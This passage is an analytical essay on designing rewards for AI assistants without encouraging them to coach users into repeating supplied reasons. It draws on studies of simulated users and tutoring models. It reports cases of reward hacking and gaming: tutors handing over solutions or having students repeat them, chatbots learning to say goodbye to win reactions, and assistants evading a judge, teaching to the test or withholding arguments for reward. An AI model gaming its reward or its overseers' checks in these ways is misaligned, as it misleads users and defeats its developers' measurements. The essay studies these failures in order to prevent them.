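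A published formula for influence shows how the wrong baseline can fail. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play games in which they had to share resources, and rewarded a program for influencing what the others did. To measure influence, they compared another player's likely next move, given what the program did, with the average of that player's likely next moves across all the actions the program could have taken, weighted by how likely each action was. They wanted more influence because it helped the programs cooperate, whereas a developer discounting supplied reasons would subtract it from the reward.

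With an assistant, that weighted average would hide the problem. If the assistant supplies the argument half the time and otherwise does something that leaves Dana at 0.05, the average is 0.325, and supplying the argument makes the reason 1.8 times as likely. If it supplies the argument 95% of the time, the average is about 0.57, and the argument seems to have almost no effect. The discount would therefore shrink as the assistant supplied the argument more often. To avoid this, the baseline has to be a fixed style of conversation rather than the assistant's current behavior.

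Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a fixed baseline. They call parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had turned out the way it would have after a default action. A system that recommends videos, for example, could earn reward for a good recommendation but none for making its users' tastes more predictable.

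That method needs a reward that depends partly on something other than the delicate thing, which here is the user's beliefs. A reason-based update reward depends entirely on what users come to believe and say, so blocking every path through their beliefs would leave nothing to train on. The developer would instead have to block the path from the assistant's argument to Dana's reason and keep the path that runs through her own thinking. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify effects along particular paths. A conversation has many steps, so separating the two paths would rest partly on assumptions.

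### Estimating the baseline

Testing with real people is the most reliable way to estimate p₀. A developer could recruit people who share Dana's opening view, have them talk to an assistant that asks only open questions, and count how many arrive at her reason. If 5 out of 100 do, the estimate is 0.05, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.02 and 0.11. The apparent twelvefold rise might then be as small as fivefold or as large as 28-fold.

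A similar count exists for web searches. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) used a collection of searches that 263 people said they would try after reading short descriptions of 100 information needs. For each idea in a search, the researchers calculated the share of people who had used it, which shows how readily people think of it before seeing any results.

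The figure for a whole group may not fit Dana, who has a cousin with a hired consultant. The list of reasons suggested earlier, which each user would write before the conversation, would be more personal. Similarly, the language learners in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) spoke alone before each dialogue, which gave the researchers a personal baseline for judging which words the learners had picked up from their partner. But a list made beforehand would leave out reasons Dana would have worked out with a little prompting.

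Both methods take people's time, and training needs estimates for thousands of conversations. One alternative is to have a language model play Dana, run the conversation many times with and without the argument, and count how often the reason appears in each case.

### Why simulated users may mislead

A simulated Dana may use information that a real Dana would not have. Ma and colleagues had eight language models write searches from the same descriptions that people had read. One description concerned a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for the symptoms of the disease in humans, but a model searched for official guidance on "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using terms that the friend would learn only from the results.

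Across 77,004 searches, about 7.4% of the specific ideas were prominent in relevant documents, though no person had used them and the description didn't support them. People checked a sample of these ideas and confirmed about two-thirds. Telling the models to stay within the description only reduced the problem, while filtering the finished searches removed nearly all the ideas the program had flagged.

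A model playing Dana was probably trained on many articles about admission tests, so it might produce the argument about essays 30% of the time without the assistant's help. The assistant would then seem to have doubled the chance of her giving that argument rather than multiplied it by twelve, so the supplied reason would keep half its reward instead of a twelfth.

The model may also play a different person in each version of the conversation. Random assignment keeps the groups alike in an experiment with people, but in *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that it doesn't guarantee this with language models, because a model works out who it is supposed to be from everything in the conversation. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If the coach is technical, the model may start playing a serious athlete, and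 if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. Similarly, an argument about essay consultants might lead the model to play a Dana who already follows debates about admissions.

Lin and colleagues check for this by asking the simulated user about things the conversation couldn't have changed, such as race or citizenship. If 60% of simulated Danas say their parents went to university after one version of the conversation and 40% say so after the other, the comparison is between different kinds of people. Specifying more about the user in advance often reduced the gap, particularly when the details related to the topic. Adding general facts such as income or region sometimes widened it, and for one model the whole procedure had little effect.

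Simulated users can also react differently from real users when they are contradicted. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and asked language models to write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, based on an OpenAI model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

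That simulator's responses depended more than real users' did on whether the chatbot was right. It disputed 48.8% of the challenges that a judge model rated mistaken and 21.1% of those the judge rated correct, compared with 23.8% and 19.3% for real users. An assistant trained on this simulator would meet strong resistance when it supplied a false argument, and the developer might conclude that users are good at rejecting false arguments. Huang did not plan this comparison in advance, and the result doesn't hold for every simulator. A second OpenAI model and two versions of Claude responded to challenges more like real users, although they pushed back too often overall, so a developer would need to check whichever simulator they use.

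Other simulated users are persuaded by almost anything. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included a persuader that only repeated one sentence saying the claim was true or false. An ordinary language model playing the listener started out almost certain that governments should not have the right to censor the internet, and real arguments barely moved it.

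The repeated sentence shifted its belief by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among six persuaders, five of them advanced language models, the repeated sentence ranked second with one simulated listener, first with another, and last with a third that Moore and colleagues had built to explicitly track its own beliefs. They assume that people would resist such a message, but even without that assumption, the change in ranking shows how much the result depends on the simulator.

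Research on customer service and sales has found other errors in simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), assistants succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which were politer and volunteered more information. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated assistants' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulators failed to represent people who were becoming less willing to buy. Because the errors differ in direction, a developer can't correct them by adding or subtracting a constant.

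### A mask, a new problem and two gates

Macina and colleagues used a different approach for their maths tutors, which does not require estimating what the student would have said alone. They changed what the test measured, then blocked the reward whenever a judge found that the tutor had given away the solution.

Each of the 8,671 practice problems came with a variant for the test. If the tutor had helped with the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, the test problem was the same sum for 34,034, which is 50. Before the test, the program applied a *mask*, which replaced everything the tutor had written with the word "(hidden)".

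The program compared the student's success on the variant after the dialogue with its success before any tutoring, using 16 attempts each time. When the student improved, the learning gain was

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student who went from 25% to 40% would have a gain of 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, because the student closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

The tutor's reward was this gain, minus a penalty for long-winded teaching, but only if the dialogue passed two *gates*. One required everything the tutor said to be correct, and the other ruled out handover. A judge model voted three times on each gate, and a dialogue that failed either gate earned −0.2 however much the student had learned. The first gate also rejected dialogues in which the tutor asked the student to repeat what the tutor had said, the trick the researchers had seen during development.

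To find out what each part did, they trained versions of a small tutor with one part missing:

| Version | Average gain on the new problem | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Without the mask | 0.24 | 13% |

The 13% is not a reliable sign that the mask did harm. In that version, more than a quarter of the tutor's messages were empty because it had used up its space on private reasoning, and an empty message can't reveal anything.

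The gains are almost the same in every row, so only the gates penalized handover. The other parts seem to have improved the teaching in ways the gain didn't measure. A separate scoring model rated single replies from the complete tutor above those of human teachers 78% of the time, but only 56% of the time for the version without the new problem.

Each percentage comes from a single training run with a simulated student. With the gates in place, nearly a third of dialogues still contained handover.

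### Why a mask would not help with Dana

In maths, the mask hides the tutor's words and leaves the student with a new problem to solve. Under R = u × q, the developer scores the reason itself, which is in Dana's own message. Hiding everything the assistant said would therefore not remove "money buys those even more easily" or change its q.

The new problem is the more useful part to borrow. A student who has copied 53 can't use it to answer a question about 34,034. Similarly, if Dana has only copied a sentence, she may not see that it fails for a university that draws names by lottery. The developer could score her answer about the lottery instead of her original reason. Nobody can mask a real person's memory, but that isn't a problem, since remembering an argument is part of holding it.

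This test would be too easy for a simulated Dana. The sentence she copied would still be in the model's input, so a capable model could apply it to the lottery even if a person who had typed the same words could not.

The gates carry over more easily. A judge could check that the assistant's claims were true and that it hadn't stated the reason, or led Dana to it, before she gave it. With the same penalty of 0.2, and a judge that catches a share d of the conversations in which the assistant supplies the argument, the average reward for supplying it would be

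0.45 × (1 − d) − 0.2 × d

This falls to 0.15, the average for asking questions, when d is about 0.46. So if the judge never wrongly fails a conversation with honest questions, it needs to catch just under half of the supplied arguments.

That is harder than it sounds because the incentives differ from those in the maths study. An assistant that supplies an argument unnoticed gets three times as much reward as one that asks questions, whereas the maths tutor gained almost nothing by giving away the solution unnoticed. Training would therefore keep reinforcing the ways of supplying arguments that the judge misses, and d would probably fall over time.

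### Paying after a later test

The developer could reward the assistant only if Dana can still use her reason later. For example, the reward could be R = u × h, where h is 1 if she passes a later test, such as the question about the lottery, and 0 if she doesn't.

| What the assistant does | Users who report an update | Of those, users who pass later | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | 30% | 80% | 0.24 |
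| Supplies a sentence to repeat | 50% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Explains the argument until the user understands it | 50% | 70% | 0.35 |

With these invented figures, the assistant does best by teaching. It loses nothing for supplying the reason, and it has a motive to check that Dana understands.

Some evidence suggests that the timing of a reward matters. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and set students work to do alone. The benefits of this appear over several problems, but Macina and colleagues rewarded their tutors after just one. The largest tutor they trained stopped requesting independent work. Its requests for the student to justify a step, which could help within a single dialogue, rose from 9% of its teaching moves to 22%. Rewarding an assistant at the end of a chat could likewise remove habits that would help Dana a month later.

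This approach makes training slow and patchy. Many users won't come back, and those who do may have heard the argument from somebody else in the meantime. By the time the results arrive, the assistant may also have changed so much that they describe an older version.

A developer could speed this up by training a model to predict from the conversation which users will pass, then rewarding the assistant based on that prediction. But when Meta used a similar prediction to train its chatbots to get heart reactions from users, the chatbots learned to say goodbye. An assistant might likewise learn to produce conversations that look as if the user understood.

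The assistant could also teach to the test. If every user gets the lottery question, the assistant can earn the reward by mentioning that the argument doesn't apply to lotteries, giving Dana a second sentence to repeat. To prevent this, the developer would need to keep changing the cases and write them after the conversation.

### Measuring reasons without rewarding them

A more cautious developer could leave users' reasons out of the reward and train on other goals, such as accuracy and helpfulness. A separate program would track how often users reported reasons the assistant had supplied and whether they could use those reasons.

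Macina and colleagues did part of this. The model that judged their finished tutors never contributed to the reward, so training could not directly fit the tutors to its weaknesses. During development, they also read conversations and had an independent judge score how much of the work the student had done. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that developers of persuasive systems could use measures of how people actually change their beliefs to constrain or audit a system, instead of training it to change those beliefs as much as possible.

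This removes the incentive to coach users, but also the incentive to draw out their thinking. The assistant would probably still explain things by default, and some users would still repeat what it told them. The developer would at least have a measurement that training hadn't distorted.

Some pressure would remain if the developer used the measurement to choose between versions. A developer who builds 20 assistants and releases the one with the fewest detected coached rationales may have picked the one that best avoids detection. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from rewarding the assistant after every conversation, and using a new set of tests for the final choice would reduce it further.

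### An assistant that keeps its best argument to itself

The overlap discount, the counterfactual discount and the gate against handover can each reward an assistant more for withholding a good argument than for stating it. In the first example, after the overlap discount, stating the argument about essays earned 0.09 and asking questions earned 0.135, so an assistant that knew exactly what was wrong with Dana's view would earn a higher reward by asking questions than by telling her.

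Replying with another question would sometimes be good teaching. But Dana might have asked for the strongest argument against her view because she has to vote on the policy tomorrow, and another question would be unhelpful and a little dishonest. Withholding reasons could do more harm when the user's belief is false. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, conversations without evidence and reasoning had about a third of the effect on beliefs that the standard conversations had.

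One reply is to lift the discount when the user asks for an argument. This respects what people want, but the assistant could learn to ask "Would you like to hear the best case against that?" and collect the full reward whenever someone says yes. The exemption would have to be limited to requests that the assistant hadn't prompted.

Another approach is to let the user try first. Under their instructions, the maths tutors could name a method once the student had made an attempt, and asking "how do I do this?" didn't count as an attempt. If the student tried and made no progress, the tutor could demonstrate the idea on a different example. With Dana, the assistant might explain how money affects music school auditions and let her make the connection to essays.

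Classroom research gives this approach slight support. In *Enhancing Science Classroom Discourse Analysis through Joint Multi-Task Learning for Reasoning-Component Classification* (2026), students drew inferences most often after a teacher responded with a further question, in 14.6% of cases, and never directly after an explanation. But teachers don't choose these moves at random, and they may explain things when they don't expect an answer or when the class is already stuck.

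The developer could also lift the discount when users credit the assistant, since a reason they don't claim as their own isn't a coached rationale. That would correct the unfairness to candid users and might encourage the assistant to remind people where an argument came from, but it wouldn't show whether they understood the argument.

A separate bonus for useful information would make withholding it less attractive, but it can easily cancel the discount. In the first example, the two approaches differ by only 0.045 in reward, so any larger bonus for stating the argument would again give supplying reasons the higher reward, even with users who will only repeat them.

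Giving the reward after a later test largely avoids this conflict, because an assistant that explains its best argument well gets a higher reward than one that hides it. A developer who can't wait for the results has to decide how much useful explanation to give up for fewer coached rationales. Nobody appears to have measured either quantity in conversations about people's opinions.
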